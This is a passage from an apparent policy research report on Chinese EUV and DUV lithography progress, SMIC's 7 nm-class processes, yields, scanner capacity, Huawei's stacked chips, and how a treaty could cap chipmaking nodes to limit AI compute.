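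*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two Korean professors who suspect political motives behind such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho thinks China may want to persuade the United States that its restrictions are futile. Kim Hyung-joon points to state-funded researchers' need to show results. These motives plausibly apply to Langdao Silex, which publicized its own machine. They are a weaker explanation for the reports about the Shenzhen prototype, which the government kept secret, although an anonymous leak can also be deliberate.

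The dates on offer for Chinese EUV differ partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Source of the date | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Government goal, according to Reuters' two sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, also in Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| Experts cited by Jo | Commercially viable machine | Probably after 2036 |
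| Repeating ASML's pace | Chips in products on sale | 2038–2043 |

The last row is a simple extrapolation from ASML's timeline. ASML told Reuters that it had its first working prototype in 2001, and VerWey records that ASML shipped the first prototypes to research centres in 2006. The first products came 18 years after the earlier date and 13 years after the later one. Adding those intervals to early 2025 gives 2043 or 2038. A research centre used one of ASML's prototypes to make the first EUV test chips in 2008, eleven years before EUV chips were on sale. China could therefore meet its 2028 goal and still be many years from making AI accelerators in volume.

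In September 2026, Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, similarly wrote that the Chinese "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. The headline applies this to EUV, but the article describes lithography tools in general. If the comparison does apply to EUV, another 15 years at ASML's pace would lead to 2041.

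China will probably be faster than that. As Koch noted, it is not starting from zero, because commercial EUV already exists. Its engineers know which of the rival designs worked, and some of them helped build it. But China cannot buy its mirrors from Zeiss, as ASML could. The mid-2030s seems a reasonable estimate for useful production, give or take several years.

### Immersion scanners made in China

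China may be closer to replacing ASML's immersion scanners, which would be the best machines left under an EUV ban. On 27 July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion scanners and planned to produce about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. Two days later, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, named the company as Aishengna, citing one anonymous source.

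Company records provide some support. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a start-up that began testing an immersion prototype in 2025. But Aishengna has no website and did not respond to questions. The anonymous source also said the company's scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

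Five machines a year is hardly mass production. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares that figure with ASML's 130. The 130 presumably includes only immersion scanners, because ASML sold 279 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025. Even 20 machines in 2027 would be less than a quarter of the roughly 90 immersion scanners that Chinese companies acquired in 2024. JP Morgan analysts added that making a few scanners is different from making ones that are accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

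Still, forecasters have underestimated this programme before. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that only a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion scanners in the mid-2030s. The July reports do not refute that forecast, since five untested machines are not commercial scale. But if Aishengna delivers 20 working scanners in 2027, the forecast will look far too cautious.

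### How a treaty ban would differ

A treaty ban would bind the states that already have EUV machines. ASML sold 92 in 2024 and 2025 alone, and owners would have to seal, surrender or scrap their machines. Members could later restart machines that were only switched off, so the method of disabling them would affect how much warning the ban gave before their use resumed.

The owners would also lose output. ASML estimates that EUV needs nine lithography steps for a 7 nm chip where DUV needs 34, according to VerWey. An EUV machine that exposes 230 wafers an hour can complete all nine steps for about 26 wafers an hour, while an immersion scanner that exposes 275 can complete all 34 for about eight. One EUV machine therefore replaces about three immersion scanners, and the 48 EUV machines that ASML sold in 2025 replace about 150, which is more than a year of ASML's immersion output. The estimate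 ignores downtime and the extra etching and deposition, which would make the loss larger.

Unlike the embargo, a treaty would forbid building the machines as well as buying them. ASML would have to close its EUV business, which has become its largest source of revenue from lithography systems. China would have to stop the Shenzhen project and its work on light sources. Inspectors could confirm ASML's shutdown much more easily than China's, since ASML's factories are well known. The Shenzhen laboratory worked with a finished prototype for months before the press learned of it, though intelligence agencies may have known earlier. A prototype that fits in one building is also easier to hide than a fab.

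The ban would therefore need to cover parts and people too. Large EUV mirrors are a good target because very few companies can make them. Light sources are harder to restrict, since some have a legitimate use in inspection equipment. The South Korean company Esol develops EUV sources for that purpose. Engineers are even harder to control. European privacy laws limit how closely ASML can track former employees. ASML won an $845 million judgment against one engineer over stolen trade secrets, but he went bankrupt and continues to work in Beijing.

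A treaty could also be reciprocal, which might be its main attraction for China. The embargo denies China EUV machines while its rivals use them. A reciprocal ban would require Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to give up working machines, whereas China would give up a prototype that has not made a chip. Chinese fabs would also have years of recent practice with multipatterning. TSMC made 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018 and could do so again, but it would lose the advantage it has gained since then. The American government would need a strong reason to accept such a treaty, such as fear of where AI was heading.

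### Could other methods outlive a ban on EUV?

The name "EUV" is a weak basis for a rule. Researchers called the technique soft X-ray projection lithography until 1993, when they renamed it to distance it from X-ray lithography, which had not worked, and associate it with DUV, which had. If a treaty banned "EUV" without defining it, a state could use a slightly different wavelength and bring back the old name.

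In 1997 a task force of SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, ranked EUV fourth among candidate lithography technologies, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. These rivals lost largely because they could not cheaply expose hundreds of wafers an hour for years, as a commercial machine must. A state trying to escape a treaty might accept much higher costs.

The older form of X-ray lithography shines X-rays through a mask held close to the wafer. No optics shrink the pattern, so the mask's pattern has to be as fine as the chip's. IBM and NTT abandoned the approach because they could not solve the problems with the masks.

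**Free-electron lasers** use a particle accelerator to produce intense light, and could replace the tin source. A machine that used one at 13.5 nm would still be an EUV machine, so a ban defined by wavelength would cover it, but a ban on tin-droplet machines would not. The accelerator could also produce shorter wavelengths. With the same optical design, halving the wavelength would halve the minimum pitch to about 10 nm, if someone could make mirrors that reflected the light.

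**Electron beams.** Drawing a pattern directly with an electron beam is very precise but slow. A 300 mm wafer contains about 700 trillion squares 10 nm across. A beam that wrote a billion squares a second would take eight days to cover the wafer once, whereas an EUV machine takes 16 seconds. Ten thousand such beams in parallel would take just over a minute, if engineers could keep them all working. Nikon worked until 2005 on electron projection, which uses a mask, but could not make it fast enough.

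The finest detail a nanoimprint machine can make depends on its stamp, so the wavelength limit on optical lithography does not apply. But the stamp touches the wafer, and any defect on the stamp can appear in every copy.

**Two-dimensional materials** are sheets one or a few atoms thick that could replace silicon in transistors, improving chips without printing finer patterns. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*, reports that the Shanghai company Yuanjiwei has opened a pilot line and hopes to develop chips equivalent to 5 nm by 2029 without EUV. The company did not define "equivalent". Its 8-inch wafers have less than half the area of the usual 300 mm wafer.

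The table shows which methods each kind of rule would cover.

| Method | Ban on "EUV" | Ban on light below 193 nm | Limit on printed pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-electron laser at 13.5 nm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X-rays | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Electron beams | No | No | Yes |
| Nanoimprint | No | No | Yes |
| Two-dimensional materials | No | No | Only if the pitch also shrinks |

A limit on what the machine can print is therefore the best basis for a treaty. The treaty could forbid equipment that prints lines at a pitch below 70 nm in one pass, by any method. Immersion scanners would remain legal because they cannot print a pitch below about 71 nm in a single exposure. Multipatterning would also remain legal unless another article banned it. Inspectors should measure the pitch on a test wafer, because a calculated resolution depends on the value that the drafters choose for k₁.

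Such a rule would need exceptions. Mask makers use electron beams, for example, and researchers need to print small samples. A limit on throughput could separate these uses from chip production, but it would have to be very low. A machine that printed one wafer an hour could make 8,760 exposures a year. If each wafer needed nine, the machine could finish about 970 wafers. With 60 large dies per wafer and a yield of 50%, that would supply about 29,000 accelerators, more than half of what Knaan Harpaz considers necessary for frontier training. At one wafer a day, it would supply about 1,200. A state could also run many slow machines, so the limit should apply to its total capacity.

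A throughput limit would also allow the development of EUV machines to continue. The Shenzhen prototype has produced no chips, so it would fall well below the limit. The exception should therefore cover only mask writing and registered research, and the treaty should separately ban work on EUV machines, whatever their throughput.

Two-dimensional transistors would fall outside all of these limits if they improved chips without a finer pitch. A cap on performance density could cover them, as long as it counted the area of every kind of transistor.

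### Strong control or spur to Chinese toolmaking?

The embargo is arguably the strongest existing control on chipmaking, because EUV machines are enormous, only one company sells them, and after seven years there is no public evidence that a complete one has reached China. Other controls have leaked much more. China has stockpiled immersion scanners, and Huawei has obtained wafers from TSMC. A treaty could use the same bottleneck, since inspectors would need to watch only one manufacturer and its main suppliers.

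Critics reply that tighter restrictions push China to build its own machines, and the timing fits. China began an aggressive campaign to recruit foreign-based chip experts in 2019, the year of the EUV refusal, with signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). Aishengna was founded in the year the Netherlands first restricted immersion scanners. CNAS answers that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency for over a decade, so new controls will not change its goal. This is probably right about the goal but less convincing about the pace. Chinese fabs that can buy from ASML have little reason to spend years debugging an inferior local scanner, and local toolmakers need those fabs as customers in order to improve.

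The embargo has still delayed China overall. Chinese fabs could have bought EUV machines in 2019 without it, but now they will not have working chips, even from a prototype, until 2028 at the earliest. Domestic work would have to be extraordinarily fast to make up for a delay of nine years or more.

The critics' argument is stronger in the longer term. Once China can build its own EUV machines, a Dutch and American embargo will have little effect. China already has some of the necessary skills. Tom's Hardware describes the deposition, cleaning and etching tools of Chinese companies such as AMEC and Naura as world-class, and Chinese chipmakers already use them in production. An EUV ban forces fabs to rely on multipatterning, which shifts more of the work to these tools that China can make itself.

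A treaty would also be easier to verify before China makes its own EUV machines. While ASML is the only manufacturer, inspectors can count every commercial EUV machine from its sales records. If China starts making them in a secret programme, inspectors will have to find those machines before they can count them.

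## SMIC's 7-nanometre chips made without EUV

SMIC has sold 7 nm-class chips since 2022 without owning an EUV machine. TSMC's original 7 nm process, which came earlier, also used no EUV. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reports that TSMC raised production of that process to more than 100,000 wafers a month on ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion scanner, and that Intel used the same series for its equivalent process. In September 2023, SMIC could still legally import improved versions of the 1980i.

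SMIC has since used immersion DUV to print finer wires than those in TSMC's 7 nm process. Its record is therefore the best evidence of what a fab could do under an EUV ban that still allowed multipatterning.

### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC calls the generations after its 14 nm process N+1, N+2 and N+3, without giving a size in nanometres. ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026) reports that SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng argues a system's computing performance matters more than the label. Xie considers China's logic chips equivalent in performance to 7 nm and 5 nm.

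Chips made on SMIC's N+1 process reached customers in 2022. N+2 appeared in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor designed by Huawei. TSMC had made the earlier Kirin 9000 on its 5 nm process, and Huawei was one of its largest customers until export controls cut Huawei off in late 2020. Huawei went back a generation in manufacturing with the 9000S to get a Chinese supplier. N+3 was used for the Kirin 9030, which appeared in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in November 2025.

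The dimensions in this table come from a teardown by Ahmad and Wagner at the research firm SemiAnalysis. Those for N+2 are calculated from the percentage changes they report. N6 is an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process that uses EUV for several layers. Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers arrange a chip's basic circuits.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
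| Gate pitch (nm) | about 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Lowest metal layer, M0, pitch (nm) | about 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Next layer, M1, pitch (nm) | about 42 | 38 | about 57 |
| Next layer, M2, pitch (nm) | about 42 | 40 | about 40 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Million transistors per mm² | not reported | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Multiplying gate pitch by cell height suggests that a basic circuit takes up 18% less area on N+3 than on N+2, a modest gain for about two years' work. In 2023, Patel and colleagues predicted that N+3 would be a 5 nm-class process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 arrived on schedule but fell short of that density.

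TechInsights, a company that analyses chips by taking them apart, reached a similar conclusion. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, the company's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) was more generous, describing its performance as approaching 5 nm class, but this was not a mea­sure of dimensions. Ahmad and Wagner treat about 138 million transistors per square millimetre as equal to TSMC's 5 nm, which puts N+3 about 18% behind. N+3 is probably best understood as a highly developed 7 nm process.

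### How SemiAnalysis worked out the process

Ahmad and Wagner's team took apart the Kirin 9030 Pro, a chip of about 140 mm², and compared it with MediaTek's Helio G99, a 29 mm² chip for cheap phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process. They cut thin slices through the Kirin's logic and memory, some across the fins and some across the gates, and photographed them with an electron microscope.

The team had to infer how SMIC had printed the fins. In the processor cores, neighbouring fins were about 32 nm apart, but the wider gaps between pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm. SMIC could have produced that pattern from temporary ridges at two different pitches, but that would be unusual. A cut that landed by accident in the chip's memory revealed a more complicated sequence of fins. A single set of ridges at a pitch of 128 nm explained both patterns. Two rounds of spacers divide that pitch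 by four, giving a regular grid of fins 32 nm apart, from which SMIC removes those it does not need.

The lowest layer of wiring, M0, also appears to need quadruple patterning. Its wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, a pattern that small errors in two successive spacer films would produce. M1 and M2 are consistent with double patterning. From the fifth layer upwards, the pitch is at least 80 nm, about the smallest that one DUV exposure can print. The team found no metal layer on N6 that needed quadruple patterning. They made only a handful of cuts and warn that the smallest dimensions are approximate.

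The team compared density using a weighted average of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (40%). By this measure, N+3 was 5% denser than N6. SMIC achieved this partly through finer printing and partly through a more compact layout, which gives each transistor only two fins, places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, and leaves a narrower gap between neighbouring cells. Two fins carry less current than three, so using only two reduces speed. TSMC offers a three-fin version of N6 for circuits that need speed, but the team found only the two-fin type in the Kirin.

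The Kirin 9030 Pro is much less efficient than the best phone chips. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, so it does more than five times as much work per unit of energy. However, Apple uses newer TSMC processes and better core designs, so the comparison exaggerates the weakness of SMIC's N+3 process.

Patel and colleagues could test N+2 more cleanly because the Kirin 9000S and a 2022 Qualcomm chip, which Samsung made on a 4 nm-class process, both contained the same core design, the Arm A510. The two versions of the core had about the same speed and power use. This suggests that N+2 was better than its generation implied, although Samsung's process was a weak standard of comparison. No test of N+3 with identical cores has appeared, so its efficiency relative to N6 remains uncertain.

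### Why one pitch cannot define a node

N+3 has a finer metal pitch than the 36 nm of Intel's 18A, so a treaty that banned metal pitches below 34 nm would outlaw N+3 but permit the 18A chips that Intel sells. Yet Ahmad and Wagner put the transistor density of N+3 38% below that of the densest version of 18A. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A has gate-all-around transistors and is much more energy-efficient.

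The M0 pitch is a poor guide because M0 wires only make short connections within a cell. Signals between cells run on higher layers, and the number of M2 wires that fit across a cell limits how small the cell can be. The rough measure used earlier, gate pitch times finest metal pitch, is misleading for the same reason. It implies that transistors take up 19% less area on N+3 than on N6, but the measured densities differ by only 5%. Gate pitch times cell height also differs by 5%, at 12,996 nm² for N+3 and 13,680 nm² for N6. Treaty inspectors could measure gate pitch and cell height on the same slices of chip.

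### What the extra steps cost

Multipatterning takes extra scanner time. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip and says a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each when made with DUV. It estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The extra exposures also add alignment errors and defects.

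Estimates of the added cost vary widely. For a 5 nm-class process, Patel and colleagues calculated that doing without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55–60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by 17–18%, which they rounded to 20%. They expected extra defects to raise the cost further. The American Enterprise Institute repeats a trade-press estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has a yield as low as 20%. At that yield, a working chip from SMIC would cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC, if the 40–50% refers to the cost per wafer and TSMC's yield on the same chip were 60%.

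Many in the industry doubt that such costs are sustainable. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Zeiss does not consider low-yield multipatterning viable in the long term. Zeiss supplies ASML's mirrors, so it has an obvious interest in this view. But experts interviewed for *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also thought further progress with DUV was unlikely to make economic sense.

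These are judgements about commercial competition. A government that wanted AI accelerators badly enough could pay several times the market price, so high costs alone would not make an EUV ban effective.

### Why defects hurt accelerators more than phones

Suppose that defects land on a wafer at random and that any defect ruins the die it hits. If D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of a die, each die has A × D defects on average. The yield, meaning the chance that a die has none, is then:

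Y = exp(−A × D)

Patel and colleagues heard from sources in China in 2023 that SMIC's N+2 process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and they put TSMC's N5 and N6 at about half that. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the expected share of dies without defects is exp(−1.4 × 0.14), or 82%, for the 1.4 cm² Kirin 9030 Pro and exp(−6.65 × 0.14), or 39%, for a 6.65 cm² accelerator die.

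| Die area | Yield at 0.07 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² (phone chip) | 91% | 82% |
| 400 mm² | 76% | 57% |
| 665 mm² (large accelerator die) | 63% | 39% |

Doubling the defect density reduces the number of working phone chips by about 9% but the number of working large accelerators by 37%. A company can therefore launch a successful phone on a process that is still poor for making large AI accelerators.

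Chipmakers usually respond to low yields by making smaller dies. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm², and its successor, the 950, has two of about 400 mm², probably because of yield. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the smaller dies would give about 45% more working silicon per wafer. A designer then needs more dies to get the same amount of computing, and better packaging to connect them.

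TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 is not a viable process for large data-centre chips because too few would work. This forecast is based on die size and the newness of the process, not on measured yields. The formula also implies low yields for these chips, but a 39% yield would still give a determined government a useful supply.

The formula also doesn't account for clustering. Real defects tend to cluster, which spoils fewer dies than the same number spread evenly. Designers can also switch off a broken part of an accelerator and sell the rest. On the other hand, a die without defects may still run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues considered these losses, known as parametric yield loss, the more important unknown at SMIC.

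### Conflicting reports of SMIC's yield

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates rest on weak evidence. In 2023 some commentators put the yield of N+2 at 10%. Patel and colleagues rejected that figure because their sources had described the yield as good, microscope images showed clean and regular structures, and people comparing phones on Chinese forums had found little variation between chips. They admitted that none of this evidence was conclusive.

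Reported yields for accelerators have been lower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* covered a claim that only 20% of Ascend 910B chips worked. The outlet doubted it, partly because making chips at that yield would be financially unreasonable. That argument is weaker because Huawei has few other suppliers and the Chinese government wants the chips. Tom's Hardware later reported the same 20% yield for dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer. In that figure, failures include dies that miss their speed or voltage targets.

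Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports the bank's forecast of 30% for the end of 2025, but Wccftech had seen only an extract from the bank's report on social media. A rumour of 60–70% for SMIC's 5 nm process has even less support. It came from one anonymous tipster, and Wccftech notes that another tipster accused the first of inventing it.

Some of the disagreement about yield may come from comparing chips of different sizes. A yield of 20% on a 665 mm² die implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that density, a 140 mm² phone chip would still yield 71%, so the same SMIC process could work well for phones and very poorly for accelerators. For large accelerator dies, 20–40% is a sensible working range. SMIC would get twice as much AI compute from each wafer at 40% as at 20%.

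### How many wafers can 90 scanners make?

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese companies acquired in 2024 could produce several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. This assumes that every machine runs nonstop at full speed.

Patel and colleagues used more cautious figures. They estimated that SMIC's 7 nm process has just over 60 lithography layers. Only about 40 are critical, but they assumed that 60 would need one of the better immersion scanners. They also assumed that SMIC uses twice the light dose on which ASML bases its advertised speed, which reduces throughput to about 165 exposures an hour. They therefore expected 15 scanners to support 30,000 wafers a month. The arithmetic is right (15 × 165 × 720 hours / 60 = 29,700), but they too assumed that the machines never stop.

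The table applies both sets of figures to 90 scanners. The 80% running time is an assumption. The last row allows for a process with more multipatterning, such as N+3.

| Case | Exposures per scanner per year | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed, no stops | 2.4 million | 60 | 3.6 million |
| 165 an hour, no stops | 1.45 million | 60 | 2.2 million |
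| 165 an hour, running 80% of the time | 1.16 million | 60 | 1.7 million |
| The same, with more multipatterning | 1.16 million | 80 | 1.3 million |

"Several million" is therefore close to a theoretical maximum. A more realistic figure is 1 to 2 million if every scanner is used for 7 nm-class chips, but many scanners serve memory makers and mature-node fabs.

Even the lowest estimate is well above what SMIC makes. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 720,000 wafers a year, which about 38 scanners could handle at 165 exposures an hour and 80% running time. That is fewer than half of the scanners bought in 2024 alone.

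Chinese companies nevertheless complain of a shortage of advanced chipmaking capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September 2026 that advanced capacity "remains very limited in China" and that phone chips compete for it with the company's Ascend accelerators (AsiaOne, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*, 2026). If scanners are plentiful, the shortage probably comes from low yields, too little of other equipment, and the time it takes to build a fab and get it working well.

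A treaty limit on the number of scanners would therefore have to be very strict to restrict advanced chips. A state that broke out of a 28 nm ceiling could move scanners from its mature fabs to 7 nm production, and would probably run short of other things before it ran short of scanners.

### The next planar processes

SMIC has published no plans for processes after N+3, but Ahmad and Wagner projected two further steps from the dimensions they had measured. Their hypothetical N+4 would reduce the cell height from 228 to 198 nm and the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm. Density would reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly that of TSMC's 5 nm process. The M2 pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm and the M1 pitch to 36 nm, so both layers would probably need quadruple patterning. Each change is plausible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to be harder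 than the move from N+2 to N+3.

N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the chip, as Intel has done. The cells could then shrink to 170 nm, raising density to about 164 million transistors per square millimetre, 44% more than N+3. The M0 pitch would be wider than N+3's, at about 34 nm, so a minimum metal pitch set just below 34 nm would ban N+3 but allow the denser N+5.

Neither projection shows that SMIC can make such chips at a tolerable yield. But both suggest that an EUV ban alone would not stop progress at 7 nm, though each further step would take longer and cost more.

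### Stacked logic

Huawei is also increasing density by stacking dies. Its LogicFolding method splits each major circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, with copper pads joining their wiring. Huawei launched the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that most of the computing circuits are on an N+3 die, and the caches (small, fast memories) are on an N+2 die bonded to it. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes were used.

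*Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), a paper by Huawei's semiconductor chief, gives the technical details. The pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with about 10 in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips, and the two dies share 50 million vertical connections. Huawei achieved this with 40 nm-generation equipment. It has made test chips with pads 1 micrometre apart and expects to reach 0.72 micrometres within three years.

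The paper reports that transistor density rose 55%, from about 155 to 238 million per square millimetre, and that the processor for AI tasks used 66% less power at the same speed. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) quotes analysts who call the chip a major breakthrough. However, the density and power figures all come from Huawei and need some interpretation.

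Huawei calculates the stack's transistor density by counting the transistors in both layers but dividing by the area of only one. If the two dies are the same size, the stack has 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon that SMIC processes, 23% fewer than the earlier flat chip. Part of the loss comes from the vertical power and signal connections, which Bùi reports take up about 8% of the lower die. Stacking puts more transistors in a phone, but AsiaOne notes that it also needs more wafers.

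Most of the power saving comes from a similar trade, in which Huawei used more silicon and ran it more slowly. It replaced the AI processor's one large core and two small ones with four large cores, and lowered the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 V and the frequency by 63%. A circuit's switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so with the same amount of active circuitry, power would have fallen to (0.55 / 0.85)² × 0.37, or 15% of its former level. It fell only to 34%, which implies that the active circuitry more than doubled. The stack also saves power because its wires are shorter, by 20% on typical cores.

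Stacking is harder for AI accelerators because yield falls as dies get larger. Huawei favours bonding whole wafers, which allows much finer alignment than placing single dies. But the fab then cannot choose which dies to pair, so some good dies are lost because they are bonded to defective ones. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the yield for a pair of 140 mm² dies is 82% × 82%, or 68%. For a pair of 400 mm² dies it is about 33%, before any losses from bonding.

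Huawei expects its stacked chips to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner point out that AMD's MI450X accelerator, measured the same way, reaches 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with 295 million on Huawei's roadmap for 2031. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, TechInsights sees little new in the approach and warns about cost, heat and design software.

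A fab limited to 28 nm or 14 nm by a node ceiling might eventually be able to stack its chips too, because the bonding equipment is not especially advanced. Stacking could make a cluster of old chips smaller and more efficient, and therefore cheaper to power and easier to hide, but it would not produce more transistors per wafer.

### Could a treaty ban multipatterning?

A ban on multipatterning would close the main route around a ban on EUV. Export controls have never directly banned the technique. They deny SMIC some tools but leave it free to use multipatterning and sell the resulting chips, which it would have to stop doing under such a treaty.

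The machines are a poor target because 28 nm fabs need them too. According to Patel and colleagues, a 28 nm fab could plausibly buy most of the deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring tools used for 7 nm, and even for 5 nm. They accuse SMIC of buying tools supposedly for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. The American Enterprise Institute says SMIC has also tested making 7 nm chips with a Chinese immersion scanner designed for 28 nm.

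If a treaty banned both EUV and every form of multipatterning, it would also prevent anyone from making modern DRAM. DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm has a pitch of 36 nm, less than half the smallest pitch that one DUV exposure can print.

Drafters could ban the technique only in logic chips, but a limit on exposures would miss self-aligned patterning, so the rule would have to limit spacer steps too. A limit of one spacer step per layer would permit double patterning, which reaches a pitch of about 38 nm, and forbid quadruple patterning. N+3's fins and M0 wires would violate this limit, but a fab could probably still make something close to N+2 by spacing its fins farther apart. The rule would take SMIC back only to about 2023.

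Limits on the finished chip are more promising. A minimum wire pitch of 80 nm for logic chips would allow 28 nm chips and exclude the 16/14 nm class. It would in effect ban multipatterned wiring, using a limit that inspectors can measure. To set the ceiling at 16/14 nm instead, a treaty could require a minimum gate pitch of 80 nm, which is comfortably between the 90 nm of TSMC's 16 nm process and the 63 nm of SMIC's N+2.

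Either rule should also set a maximum number of transistors per square millimetre, because power wiring on the back of the chip can raise density without a finer pitch. The treaty should include the area of every layer of processed silicon when calculating this density. Otherwise, Huawei's method of counting would make a stack of old chips look like a new node. The treaty should also limit the number of layers separately.

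Inspectors could check some chips without entering a fab, as SemiAnalysis did using phones on public sale. But a state that wanted accelerators for its own data centres would not need to sell them, so inspectors would still have to take wafers from the fabs.

They would also have to watch more than one company. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its Chinese rival Hua Hong at the government's direction. Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have built their own design software after losing access to American products, so withholding software would not stop them either.

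## Compute per wafer on AI chips from 28 to 3 nanometres

Transistor density gives only a rough idea of what a ceiling would remove, because an accelerator's speed also depends on how its designers use the transistors. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI accelerators, has published specifications for chips on six successive processes, which make it possible to compare real products. A wafer of its newest chips does about 210 times as much arithmetic as a wafer of its 28 nm chips from the mid-2010s. Better manufacturing accounts for a factor of between 11 and 34, and better design for the rest. A node ceiling would remove the manufacturing gain, but engineers could still apply the design improvements to a new 28 nm chip.

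### From datasheet to wafer

Rectangular dies cannot fill a round wafer, so the number of dies is smaller than the ratio of the two areas. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer = π × d² / (4 × A) − π × d / √(2 × A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. NVIDIA's A100 has a die of 826 mm². On a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 85.6 and the second 23.2, which leaves 62 whole dies. Each does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (312 TFLOP/s), so a wafer of A100s with no defects would do about 19,300 TFLOP/s.

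NVIDIA often quotes datasheet speeds that assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed when two of every four numbers are zero. Programmers basically ignored it because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s with sparsity, so its ordinary, or dense, speed is about 989 TFLOP/s.

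The table gives dense 16-bit speeds, except for the M40, which has no faster 16-bit mode, so it is listed at its 32-bit speed. The M40's specifications come from NVIDIA (2017), those of the P100, V100 and A100 from NVIDIA (2020), and the H100's die area from NVIDIA (2022). Rubin, the newest chip, has two dies in one package. Its speed comes from NVIDIA, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at around 800 mm².

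| Chip | Process | Die area (mm²) | Chips per wafer | TFLOP/s per chip | PetaFLOP/s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 | 28 nm | 601 | 90 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| P100 | 16 nm | 610 | 88 | 21.2 | 1.9 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 | 63 | 125 | 7.9 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 | 62 | 312 | 19.3 |
| H100 | 5 nm class | 814 | 63 | 989 | 62.3 |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 2 × about 800 | 32 | 4,000 | 128 |

These figures assume that every die works, but they allow for some defective parts within a die. An A100 die has 128 processing blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, but the product uses only 108. The H100 uses 132 of 144. NVIDIA can therefore still sell dies with a few broken blocks.

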